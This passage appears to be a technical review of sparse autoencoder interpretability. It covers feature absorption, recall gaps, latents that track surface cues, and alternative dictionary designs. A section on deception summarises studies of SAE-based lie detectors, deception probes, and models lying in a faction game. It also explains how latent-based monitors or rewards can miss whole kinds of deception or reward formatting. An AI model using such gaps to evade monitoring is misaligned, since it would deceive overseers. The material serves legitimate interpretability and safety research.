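To measure how common cases like "short" are, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate them from ordinary splitting. They trained k-sparse probes with k rising from 1 to 15 and counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, where separate latents cover lower-case and upper-case words, F1 rises by about 0.08 from k = 1 to k = 2 and by less than 0.01 at each later step. For N, each step adds less than 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would separate these two patterns about equally well. Sparser SAEs had more splits per letter.

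The latents found in this way are the letter's main latents. The absorption rate then follows from four steps:

1. Collect the tokens that start with the letter, that the probe classifies correctly, and on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random 200.
2. For each token, estimate how much ablating each active latent would change $m$. The study used integrated gradients, an approximation that is cheaper than rerunning the model for every latent.
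3. Find the latent with the largest effect, and require its effect to exceed that of the runner-up by at least 1.0.
4. Require this latent's cosine similarity with the probe to be above 0.025.

A token that passes counts as absorbed, and the rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly as the letter}}$$

The thresholds are loose and were chosen by inspecting cases. The similarity threshold mainly saves computation by excluding latents unrelated to the letter, and most absorbing latents have similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. Any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead over the runner-up would work about as well. A clear case such as "short" passes by a wide margin.

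Suppose the probe correctly identifies 500 S-words, the main latents are silent on 120 of them, and 70 of those pass the ablation test. The absorption rate is 70/500, or 0.14, while recall is 380/500, or 0.76. The absorption rate leaves out the other 50 misses because their cause is uncertain, but a reward based on the main latents would be wrong on all 120. The measure also treats a lower-case latent's silence on upper-case words as splitting, so a reward that used only one of a letter's several main latents would be wrong on even more words.

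### What the first-letter counts show

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. The average rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Rates also varied widely between letters within the same SAE, so an average over 26 letters doesn't reliably indicate the rate for any one latent.

To check whether absorption occurs outside Gemma Scope, they trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. Most of the SAEs used the standard L1 penalty, but some of those on the Llama model used TopK. The L1 SAEs on Qwen2 had an L0 of 25 to 50 and explained 77% to 83% of the variance in the activations. Absorption appeared in both models and with both kinds of SAE, but the runs were few and did not compare its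 size between designs.

The counts are probably too low. The measure requires a single dominant absorbing latent, so it misses words whose first-letter information is spread over two or three latents. It also requires the main latents not to fire at all, so it misses partial absorption, in which a main latent still fires weakly.

The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. The model reads "dog" at one position and answers at a later one, so attention has to copy the first letter to the later position, which happens around layer 18. In later layers, ablating anything at "dog" barely changes the answer, whether or not a latent there has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in those layers but cannot show it with this method. This matters for abstract concepts, which people often read from the middle or later layers.

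They proposed a variant without ablation, which measures how much of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from each latent. For latent $l$, with value $f_l$ and decoder direction $d_l$, and a probe direction $p$, this share is

$$\frac{f_l \,(d_l \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

where $x$ is the activation. The variant works at every layer and can count several absorbing latents or a weakly firing main latent. The price is weaker evidence, because it shows that a latent carries the direction and does not show that the model uses it. SAEBench, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, scores absorption in a similar way.

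*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the SAEBench absorption score with an example of ten words that start with S. The main latent fires on seven, and other latents represent the letter on the remaining three, so absorption is 30%. The paper describes the three as not purely false negatives, because other latents compensate for them. That is right for anyone who reads the whole dictionary, but a reward based on the main latent alone would still miss all three words.

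### Weekdays, colours and other families

Text seldom depends on a word's first letter, so an SAE might treat first letters worse than concepts that matter for meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the measurement to ten families of words, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used natural occurrences of these words in the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other text, instead of a spelling prompt. They trained a linear probe to recognise each family from the activations, then used sparse probes to find the family's main latents.

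They trained the SAEs themselves on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and 300 million tokens of web text, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They wanted to compare a new design with existing ones, but the results for the two standard designs, TopK and BatchTopK, are useful on their own.

They report two scores. Full absorption is the share of tokens the probe classifies correctly on which all main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the probe component. Mean absorption measures how much other latents contribute when the main latents, active or not, supply too little. All figures in the table are percentages.

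| Concept and score | SAE type | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, full | TopK | 22.0 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| | BatchTopK | 14.8 | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| First letters, mean | TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| | BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 |
| Families, full | TopK | 27.1 | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| | BatchTopK | 30.0 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
| Families, mean | TopK | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| | BatchTopK | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |

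Full absorption limits recall. If the main latents do not fire on 27% of the weekday, colour and other family words that the probe recognises, their recall on those words is at most 73%. By full absorption, the families did about as badly as first letters or somewhat worse, so the misses are not specific to spelling. By mean absorption they did much worse, with latents other than the main ones supplying around half or more of the general direction.

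(The mean can be lower than the full score because it counts only absorbing latents with a similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe, while the full score accepts 0.025. A latent like number 1085 would qualify for both, but many absorbing latents would qualify only for full absorption.)

The effect of L0 is less clear than in the first-letter study. Mean absorption rose with L0 for both SAE types, whereas Chanin and colleagues found the opposite and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* infers the opposite from SAEBench results. The scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. When more latents may fire, more of them can carry a little of the general direction while the main latent also fires, and only the mean score counts this. Full absorption is closer to the original rate, and for families it fell slightly as L0 rose. For first letters, it rose with BatchTopK and ended lower with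 TopK. At an L0 of 120, the TopK family scores had standard deviations of 18 points (mean) and 14 points (full) across the three seeds, so small differences in those rows mean little.

Absorption showed no clear trend with width either. As width grew from 12,288 to 49,152 latents at an L0 of 60, full first-letter absorption rose from 17.0% to 25.5% with TopK, but fell and then rose with BatchTopK. Four-fold changes in width on one small model are a weaker test than the Gemma Scope comparison, which covered far more SAEs. Still, it isn't safe to assume that choosing an SAE with a different width or L0 would reliably remove the gaps.

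These SAEs looked good by the usual measures. At an L0 of 120, replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions preserved more than 99% of its predictive performance, on a scale where deleting the activations scores zero. Automated descriptions predicted where latents fire with 86% to 88% accuracy. Shi and colleagues make the more general point that an SAE can score well on common evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

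Dalili and Mahdavi also tested a larger model, Mistral-7B, using a published SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 285. On first letters, its full absorption was 17.0% and its mean absorption 66.1%. The main latents thus usually fired, but they supplied only a minority of the first-letter direction. A monitor that checks whether a latent fires at all would have done much better on this SAE than a reward proportional to the latent's value.

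The roughly circular arrangement of weekdays and months gives those families a further reason to split. Suppose an SAE must reconstruct every point of a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 and may use only one latent at a time. Each latent then covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the circle needs 32 latents, and halving the permitted error doubles the number. If two latents may fire together, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature of dimension $d$ and size $t$, with at most $k < d$ active latents and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of latents must grow at least as fast as

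$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

The theorem does not prove that training must produce such a dictionary, since an SAE may activate enough latents to avoid the problem. But the Mistral SAE did spread months across many latents. Among the 77 latents that responded to month names, the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total activation. A person looking for a single month latent in this dictionary would instead find many that each capture a small part of the representation.

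They also tested whether each family had a latent that fired on at least half of its examples with a precision of at least 0.2, which is a low bar. In a set of SAEs with 12,288 latents, nearly every setting had such a latent for all ten families, but the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 240 had one for only seven.

### New texts like the old ones

Both kinds of measurement start from a concept that a person has chosen, which the latent may never have represented. Latent 6510, for example, may detect "starts with S, except for some very common words", in which case its label is wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the concept from the latent's own behaviour. They test the latent on new texts that imitate the examples that activate it, and define its sensitivity as the share of these new texts on which it fires.

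The researchers drew each latent's examples, short excerpts around a firing, from two million tokens of ordinary text. They took the ten strongest firings and sampled five more, favoring stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new texts from these examples alone. The researchers left out verbal descriptions of the latent because these were sometimes too general and made the generated texts less likely to activate it. The new texts seldom copied long passages. A new text and an example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of comparisons, while two original examples did so in 3.7%.

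A latent may fail to fire on a generated text because the text is a poor imitation of the genuine examples. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 102 texts, each beside genuine examples for some latent, without revealing where the text came from. Of the 62 generated texts on which the latent had failed to fire, the annotators gave 79% the top rating, indistinguishable from the examples, and rated only one as unrelated. They gave genuine examples the top rating 83% of the time. This is good evidence that most of the failures were real misses, at least for latents with clear descriptions, the only ones checked.

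Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. The researchers measured 29 Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values from 20 to 200. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with L0. Both trends remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire, and both agree with the first-letter study. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

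Absorption would explain the effect of width, but the test does not establish this because it does not check for a latent that fired instead. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated score for how well a description fits, so filtering latents by that score would remove few of the insensitive ones.

These averages are lower bounds on the problem in one respect, because the test left out many latents. It kept only those that fired at least 15 times in the two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their excerpts after truncation to about ten tokens on each side. This excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. The excluded latents fire rarely or need a longer context, and a latent for deception is likely to do both.

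The test also does not cover any part of a concept that is missing from the latent's examples, such as upper-case words for a lower-case L latent. An average sensitivity of 0.93 is therefore consistent with the much lower recall that the first-letter and family measurements imply.

### Deception and harm

The concepts that people most want to reward or penalise have been studied less. No known study published in 2026 or earlier measures how often a single latent for deception or harmful content fails to activate on true instances. Related experiments address different questions.

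*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector built from 1,598 latents whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". The detector is a logistic regression trained on each latent's maximum, minimum and average over a response. It caught most lies while wrongly flagging as few as 0.1% of truthful responses, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful ones. If one latent does not activate on a kind of lie, the classifier can rely on others, so its success does not show that any single latent rarely misses lies.

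*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained deception probes on the latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 27B and compared them with probes on the raw activations. On most datasets, the probes on latents did about as well or slightly worse. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information about deception. But an SAE that absorbs a concept also keeps the information, in more specific latents, so this result doesn't show whether a deception latent fires reliably or misses many cases.

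*The Secret Agenda* (2025) studied a game in which models lie about which faction they belong to. In an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers found latents with automatic labels related to deception, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned them up or down while the model played. None of these changes stopped the model from lying. The researchers suggest that the SAE may not capture the mechanism of strategic lying or that the labels may be wrong. The latents may also have gaps like the one on "short", since turning down a latent that is already inactive changes nothing. The experiment tested whether the latents control the behaviour but did not record how often they fired on lies, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

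Absorption is harder to measure for deception than for spelling because the original absorption rate needs exact labels, a probe that is nearly always right, and a prompt that the model answers with a single token. The method that Dalili and Mahdavi used for word families drops the last requirement. It could in principle work for deception if someone collected labelled examples sorted by kind, such as false denials, invented sources and misleading omissions, and counted how often the latent fails to fire on each kind. The absorption score would still cover only examples that the probe classifies correctly, so it would leave out any kind of deception that both the probe and the latent miss. The latent's recall on the labelled examples would include those misses.

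The existing results beyond spelling still concern concepts that can mostly be identified from the word alone. "Tuesday" is a weekday in almost any sentence, and the SAE can easily give it a latent of its own. But whether a statement is a lie depends on the rest of the conversation and on what the model represents as true. A concept like lying might have no general latent, and the measured rates for letters and weekdays do not indicate how likely that is.

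## Latents that fire on what accompanies a concept

A latent named "reasoning" or "deception" may fire on texts that contain neither. Hedging, which mixes correlated features in one latent, can cause these false alarms, and so can the way people choose latents. They usually compare texts that contain a concept with texts that don't and pick the latents whose activations differ most. A latent chosen this way may respond to words typical of the concept or to the form of the texts in which it occurs. It may also match the labels by chance, because the search covered tens of thousands of latents.

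### Words typical of the concept

When language models reason step by step, they often write words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether supposed reasoning latents respond to more than these words. They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. They ranked latents by Cohen's d, the difference between a latent's average values on reasoning and ordinary text, divided by the pooled standard deviation of those values. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they took the 100 highest-ranked latents as candidates.

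For each candidate latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few into the ordinary texts. In some tests, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted phrases of two or three tokens, or a token together with the words that usually come before it. They used Cohen's d to measure how much each method raised the latent's value, and categorized the latent by its strongest result across all methods.

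| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's d | Range over 14 combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% of latents | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 10–55% | 26% |

These figures cover two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on reasoning. Across all 22 combinations, which include three older models, Ma and colleagues report that inserted words activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, counting small effects. Using the strongest of several insertion methods also moves latents into higher categories, and a large d doesn't mean that the latent fired as strongly as it does on real reasoning. Still, inserting a few words into unrelated text had a large effect on nearly half of the candidates on average.

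In a harder test of the remaining latents, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one responds to, then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent reached at least half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that value. The search ran for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 latents tested qualified as a reasoning latent, and the procedure classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. Many fired on openings such as "Let's break down" or on academic phrases such as "We are given".

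A simple model shows how sparsity could favour such cues. Suppose a reasoning activation contains a fixed cue of strength 1 and a varied part, also of average squared size 1, spread over 100 perpendicular directions. With a penalty weight of 0.6 and the correct dictionary, the best sparse code subtracts 0.3 from the size of every component and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue shrinks to 0.7. The varied components have a typical size of only 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero, and the code keeps about 0.04% of their total squared size. Ma and colleagues prove that this loss grows rapidly with the number of directions. Unlike absorption, the loss needs no child feature and happens even when the dictionary is correct.

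The model assumes, however, that different instances of reasoning share only the cue. If they also shared a stable reasoning direction, the sparse code could keep that too. Under the model's assumption, a linear probe would also rely on the cue, because the part that varies between instances averages to zero. The theory therefore explains how a latent can come to track a cue instead of reasoning, but it does not show that latents are more prone to this than probes.

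The experiments have similar limits. An adversarial search may find counterexamples to almost any detector, and Ma and colleagues did not run the same search on a supervised probe. They acknowledge that a latent could respond to both a cue and reasoning, or that many latents could represent reasoning together. But for a reward based on one latent, false alarms matter even if the latent also carries some information about reasoning.

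Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) argue for reasoning latents in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They found that amplifying these latents raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer, and they report evidence that the latents exist only in models with reasoning abilities. When Ma and colleagues amplified their own top three candidates in a Gemma model, accuracy on two benchmarks stayed the same or fell. The two groups amplified different latents in different models, so the results don't contradict each other. Amplifying a latent also doesn't show what it detects. A latent for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and reason for longer, but still fire on "wait" in a shopping list.

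### The form of a text

A latent can also respond to how complete or well formatted a text is. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while looking for latents for good reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took outputs from reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3, and kept 1,000 with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts. They used the rewards to select the texts but not in the SAE's loss.

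They measured how well the latents separated the two classes with the silhouette score. For each text, this score compares the average distance $a$ to texts of its own class with the average distance $b$ to texts of the other class:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average is near 1 when the clusters are tight and distinct and near 0 when the classes overlap. They also ran the same 2,000 outputs through a generic SAE trained on ordinary text.

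| | Curated SAE | Generic SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Selected latents, compressed into a map | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Nagilla and colleagues obtained the 0.79 only after two further steps. They kept the latents that individually separated the classes, then compressed their values with UMAP, a method that draws nearby points close together on a map. No latent in the generic SAE passed the selection threshold, so they used the 50 that differed most between classes. They attribute the high score to in-sample fitting, because they selected latents for separating these texts and then measured the separation on the same texts.

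Much of the difference between good and bad texts could be detected without any activations. A classifier based on words and short phrases reached an AUC of about 0.84. AUC is the probability that a random good text scores higher than a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using only length, whether the reasoning block was closed and whether the final answer was boxed reached 0.70. Among the good texts, 99% had a boxed answer and all closed the reasoning block, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. Good texts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453.

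Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether the model completed its answer. The three features recover more than half of the word classifier's advantage over guessing. But the word classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and formatting cues, so other wording also distinguishes the classes, and some of it may reflect better reasoning. Comparing only texts with boxed answers would be a more direct test, and the bad class had about 690 of them. The study is also small, with 500 training steps and single runs, and the 0.70 has a standard deviation of 0.20. It shows that the separation can't be treated as a measure of reasoning quality, but gives only a rough estimate of how much is form.

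In training, such a latent could reward a model for closing its reasoning block and boxing an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

Shi and colleagues describe a clearer control from a study of a model trained on chess games. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, SAE latents appeared to reconstruct the position with a score of 0.52. When the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which can be guessed without following the game, the score fell to 0.01.

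### Chance matches

A latent unrelated to a concept can look like a good detector of it if someone searches enough latents. Suppose 50 of 100 labelled texts contain the concept, and every latent fires at random on half of all texts. Each latent agrees with the labels on 50 texts on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that a given latent agrees on 71 or more is about 1 in 62,000, so among 73,728 independent latents, about one will.

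*Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives the general rule for the best of many chance scores. If $m$ independent scores follow a standard normal distribution, the probability that the best is at most $t$ is $\Phi(t)^m$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability for a single score. The typical best score $t^*$ satisfies $1-\Phi(t^*) = 1/m$. For 73,728 latents, $t^*$ is about 4.2 standard deviations, or 71 correct texts out of 100. With 1,000 texts, it corresponds to an accuracy of only 57%, so more labels reduce the problem quickly. Testing on fresh texts reveals the problem directly, because the winning latent's accuracy falls to about 50%.

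*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested a related problem on language models by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions trained with parts frozen at random values. For concepts such as a person's profession, the language of a text or a news topic, it fitted a probe to the single latent whose average value differed most between positive and negative examples. The table shows the probes' accuracy for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, where guessing would score 0.50. For the frozen versions, it gives the better result from two kinds of random starting values.

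| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Encoder frozen at random directions | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The last row is the clearest test because the encoder determines when a latent fires. In that row, training could adjust each latent's threshold but not its encoder direction, yet the best latent still did much better than guessing. The researchers conclude that a dictionary this large will always contain some latents that correlate with a concept by chance.

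A random direction nearly always overlaps a little with the concept's direction. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, the overlap has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the largest overlap among 73,728 random directions is about 0.09. If the two classes lie six standard deviations apart along the concept's direction, enough for a nearly perfect probe, and the activations otherwise vary equally in all directions, the best random latent would classify about 60% of texts correctly. This figure is only illustrative, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Unlike chance agreement with a sample of 100 labels, this accuracy would persist on new texts of the same kind. But less than a tenth of the latent's variation would come from the concept's direction, so a reward based on it would mostly respond to other things.

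Two other papers cast further doubt on the usual evidence that a latent represents a concept. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts without training, using only the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. The dictionary achieved 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy in sparse probing. Readable labels are also weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often had description scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

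Evidence also suggests that trained dictionaries learn something random ones do not. In *Sanity Checks*, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons, and the gap was wider at layer 19 than at layer 12. *Sanity Checks* describes its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Shi and colleagues report that random dictionaries do worse than trained ones at controlling a specific task through edits to a few latents. On synthetic data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that a trained TopK decoder matched the true features with a score of 0.87, against 0.30 for a random dictionary. These results support SAEs as dictionaries, but someone choosing one latent as a reward still has to rule out a chance match for it.

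### Absorbing latents as readouts

Absorption can also mislead someone who chooses a latent by the effect of ablating it instead of by when it fires. Suppose someone looks for a latent that detects words starting with S by ablating each active latent on the prompt for "short". They would choose the latent for "short", which has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction but would miss almost every other S-word.

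The two-feature code in the earlier calculation shows how misleading the decoder can be. The absorbing latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's, yet the latent fires on only a fifth of the parent's occurrences. Its precision is perfect in this example because the child never occurs without the parent. If the child sometimes occurs without the parent, some absorption can remain, and the absorbing latent also fires when the parent is absent.

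Suppose a reward penalises a latent that fires on citations of obscure court cases, which the model usually invents, and that this latent has absorbed part of a "false claim" direction. Among 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, it fires on 40 false citations and 2 genuine ones. Its precision for falsehood is 40/42, or 0.95, and ablating it might well change the model's judgement of those citations. The reward would still miss the other 60 false claims and penalise the 2 genuine citations. If whoever chose the latent tested it mainly on legal answers, its recall would look much higher than 0.40.

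### Separating the concept from its correlates

Counterfactual pairs change the concept while keeping the wording and form as similar as possible. To distinguish falsehood from precision, for example, one can write four versions of a claim about the Peace of Westphalia:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | signed in 1648 | signed in 1684 |
| Vague | signed in the seventeenth century | signed in the eighteenth century |

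A latent for falsehood should activate differently between the columns, and a latent for precision between the rows. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* supports using close comparisons. It found that automated explanations of latents tend to be too broad, and that similar sentences without the described property are better at exposing this. Good pairs are harder to write for a concept such as deception, because removing the deception usually changes much of the text.

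One direct test of whether a latent fires on words that typically accompany a concept is to insert those words into unrelated text. The words should come from the examples that activate the latent most strongly, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. Inserting neutral words as well would show whether any disruption of the text raises the latent's value. A latent that doesn't respond to the inserted words may still depend on length or formatting, which needs a separate test, such as comparing complete answers that differ only in correctness.

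Testing on held-out domains helps detect a correlate that is specific to one source of text. Someone might choose a latent using mathematical text, then measure its precision and recall on legal or medical text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* includes such tests for probes trained on latents. These tests miss cues common to both domains, such as "therefore". Shuffling the labels and repeating the search can also give an estimate of chance matches in a small sample. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) does this to audit language models' errors, and warns that finding no equally strong match in the shuffled data doesn't prove that the original match is genuine.

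Ablation tests whether the model uses a latent, and the result depends on where researchers measure it. They usually measure at the token where the latent fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same starting point on Gemma 2 2B and found that this token was the same in any two SAEs for only about 14% of latents. When he measured all six at common tokens, the share of variation that had seemed to come from differences between the SAEs on particular latents fell from 7.6% to almost nothing. To separate a concept from a cue, researchers should include some tokens where the latent fires without the suspected cue. A latent with a large effect can still be a poor detector of the whole concept, as the latent for "short" shows, so recall needs a separate test.

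## Whether a different dictionary closes the gaps

Most of the SAEs in these measurements have standard designs, so absorption might be a defect of those designs that better training would remove. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They blame "myopic training objectives" and propose a different loss.

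### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains all of them. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $M$ is the list of dictionary sizes, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A latent has the same value in every dictionary that contains it. In a standard SAE, the "starts with S" latent can be inactive on "short" because the latent for "short" also supplies the "starts with S" direction. If only a larger dictionary contains the latent for "short", the smaller one has to reconstruct "short" without it, and its reconstruction error increases when the "starts with S" latent is inactive.

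In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the small dictionary contains only latent 1, for the parent feature, and the large one contains both latents. In the faithful code, the small dictionary misses the child feature on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. In the absorbing code, latent 1 is inactive on those tokens, so the small dictionary misses both features and the error rises to 0.10. If the penalty applies once to the whole code, absorption still reduces it by 0.029 times the penalty weight $\lambda$. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7, whereas the four-feature experiment produced absorption with a weight of 0.00003.

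Bussmann and colleagues confirmed the effect on synthetic data with a tree of 20 features. In a standard SAE, the parent latent stopped firing when a child feature was present, but in a Matryoshka SAE it kept firing.

The loss protects a general latent only from latents that enter at later levels. If a parent and child enter at the same level, every reconstruction can use both or neither, and the pressure to absorb is the same as without nesting. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so more than half of the latents entered at the last level. A common property such as a first letter is likely to have a latent among the first 2,048. A rare one such as deception might enter at the last level together with its more specific children, and nesting would not protect it from them.

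Nesting can also bring back hedging, because the small dictionaries have fewer latents than there are features. If latent 1 in the two-feature example turns by an angle $\theta$ towards the child, the small dictionary's error is the same as for the earlier single-latent SAE, and is lowest at about 13 degrees. The large dictionary adds an error of $0.20\sin^2\theta$, because latent 2 can correct the error on tokens with both features but not on those with the parent alone. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the total is lowest at about 7 degrees, where the child's share of the direction is about 0.12 times the parent's, half the mixing of the single-latent SAE. Latent 1 then fires at 0.99 on the parent alone and 1.11 when both are present, which is a much smaller error for a reward than not firing at all. The error could be worse if the child can also occur alone, because the mixed latent may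 then fire when the parent is absent. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure hedging.

### Absorption scores

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, measure absorption without ablation and define the score for a word as

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

where $M$ is the main latents' contribution along the probe direction and $A$ is the contribution of absorbing latents. The score is zero if the main latents supply the whole component. The final figure is an average over words that the probe classifies correctly. Bussmann and colleagues used this test on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

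| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE kept nearly all of the first-letter direction in one latent per letter, but its reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, the reconstructions preserved more of the model's predictive performance, but absorption increased.

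Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in all the other designs but only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs. At L0 values above 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the rest across the benchmark's tests. These results don't independently confirm the first study, because the two papers share authors and baseline SAEs.

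Dalili and Mahdavi found a different pattern on GPT-2 Small. The table shows full absorption, which is the percentage of words on which another latent replaces all the main ones. It also includes their own design, the subspace-aware SAE.

| Concept | SAE type | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | Better of TopK and BatchTopK | 14.8 | 21.4 | 17.8 |
| | Matryoshka | 19.3 | 35.0 | 46.6 |
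| | Subspace-aware | 16.3 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Word families | Better of TopK and BatchTopK | 27.1 | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| | Matryoshka | 18.0 | 25.2 | 22.3 |
| | Subspace-aware | 0.8 | 10.9 | 0.8 |

On first letters, the Matryoshka SAE was clearly worse than the standard designs at the two higher L0 values. On families such as weekdays and colours, it was better only at an L0 of 60.

The size of the model may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so an L0 of 240 is nearly a third of the number of dimensions, while an L0 of 40 in Gemma 2 2B is less than 2%. Bussmann and colleagues saw Matryoshka SAEs deteriorate at high L0 in a chess model with 512 dimensions. The scoring also differs. By default, SAEBench counts even tiny contributions from other latents as absorption, while Dalili and Mahdavi required a large one. The results support Matryoshka SAEs for first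 letters in Gemma 2 2B at low L0, but we can't safely assume that the design removes absorption in general.

Less absorption also doesn't guarantee a better detector. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well a single latent could classify texts by properties such as language, profession and sentiment. Among the SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the original ReLU design with an L0 above 200 gave the best results, even though ReLU SAEs had worse absorption than every other design tested.

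### Groups of directions and other repairs

The subspace-aware SAE replaces single latents with groups. In the GPT-2 version, each group has six decoder directions. The encoder computes six numbers for each group, and the SAE keeps the 20 groups whose numbers are largest overall. An active group counts as one of the 20 however many of its directions it uses, so switching some off doesn't make room for another group. A weekday group can represent Monday and Tuesday as different mixtures of its directions.

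This design had the least absorption in most of the comparisons above. It preserved 98.7% of GPT-2's predictive performance at an L0 of 120, compared with at least 99.6% for the other designs, and automated descriptions predicted its activity somewhat less well. The family comparison gives groups an advantage because it treats all six directions as one unit but each latent of a standard SAE as a separate unit. But the first-letter test scored the six coordinates separately and still found less absorption at the two higher L0 values.

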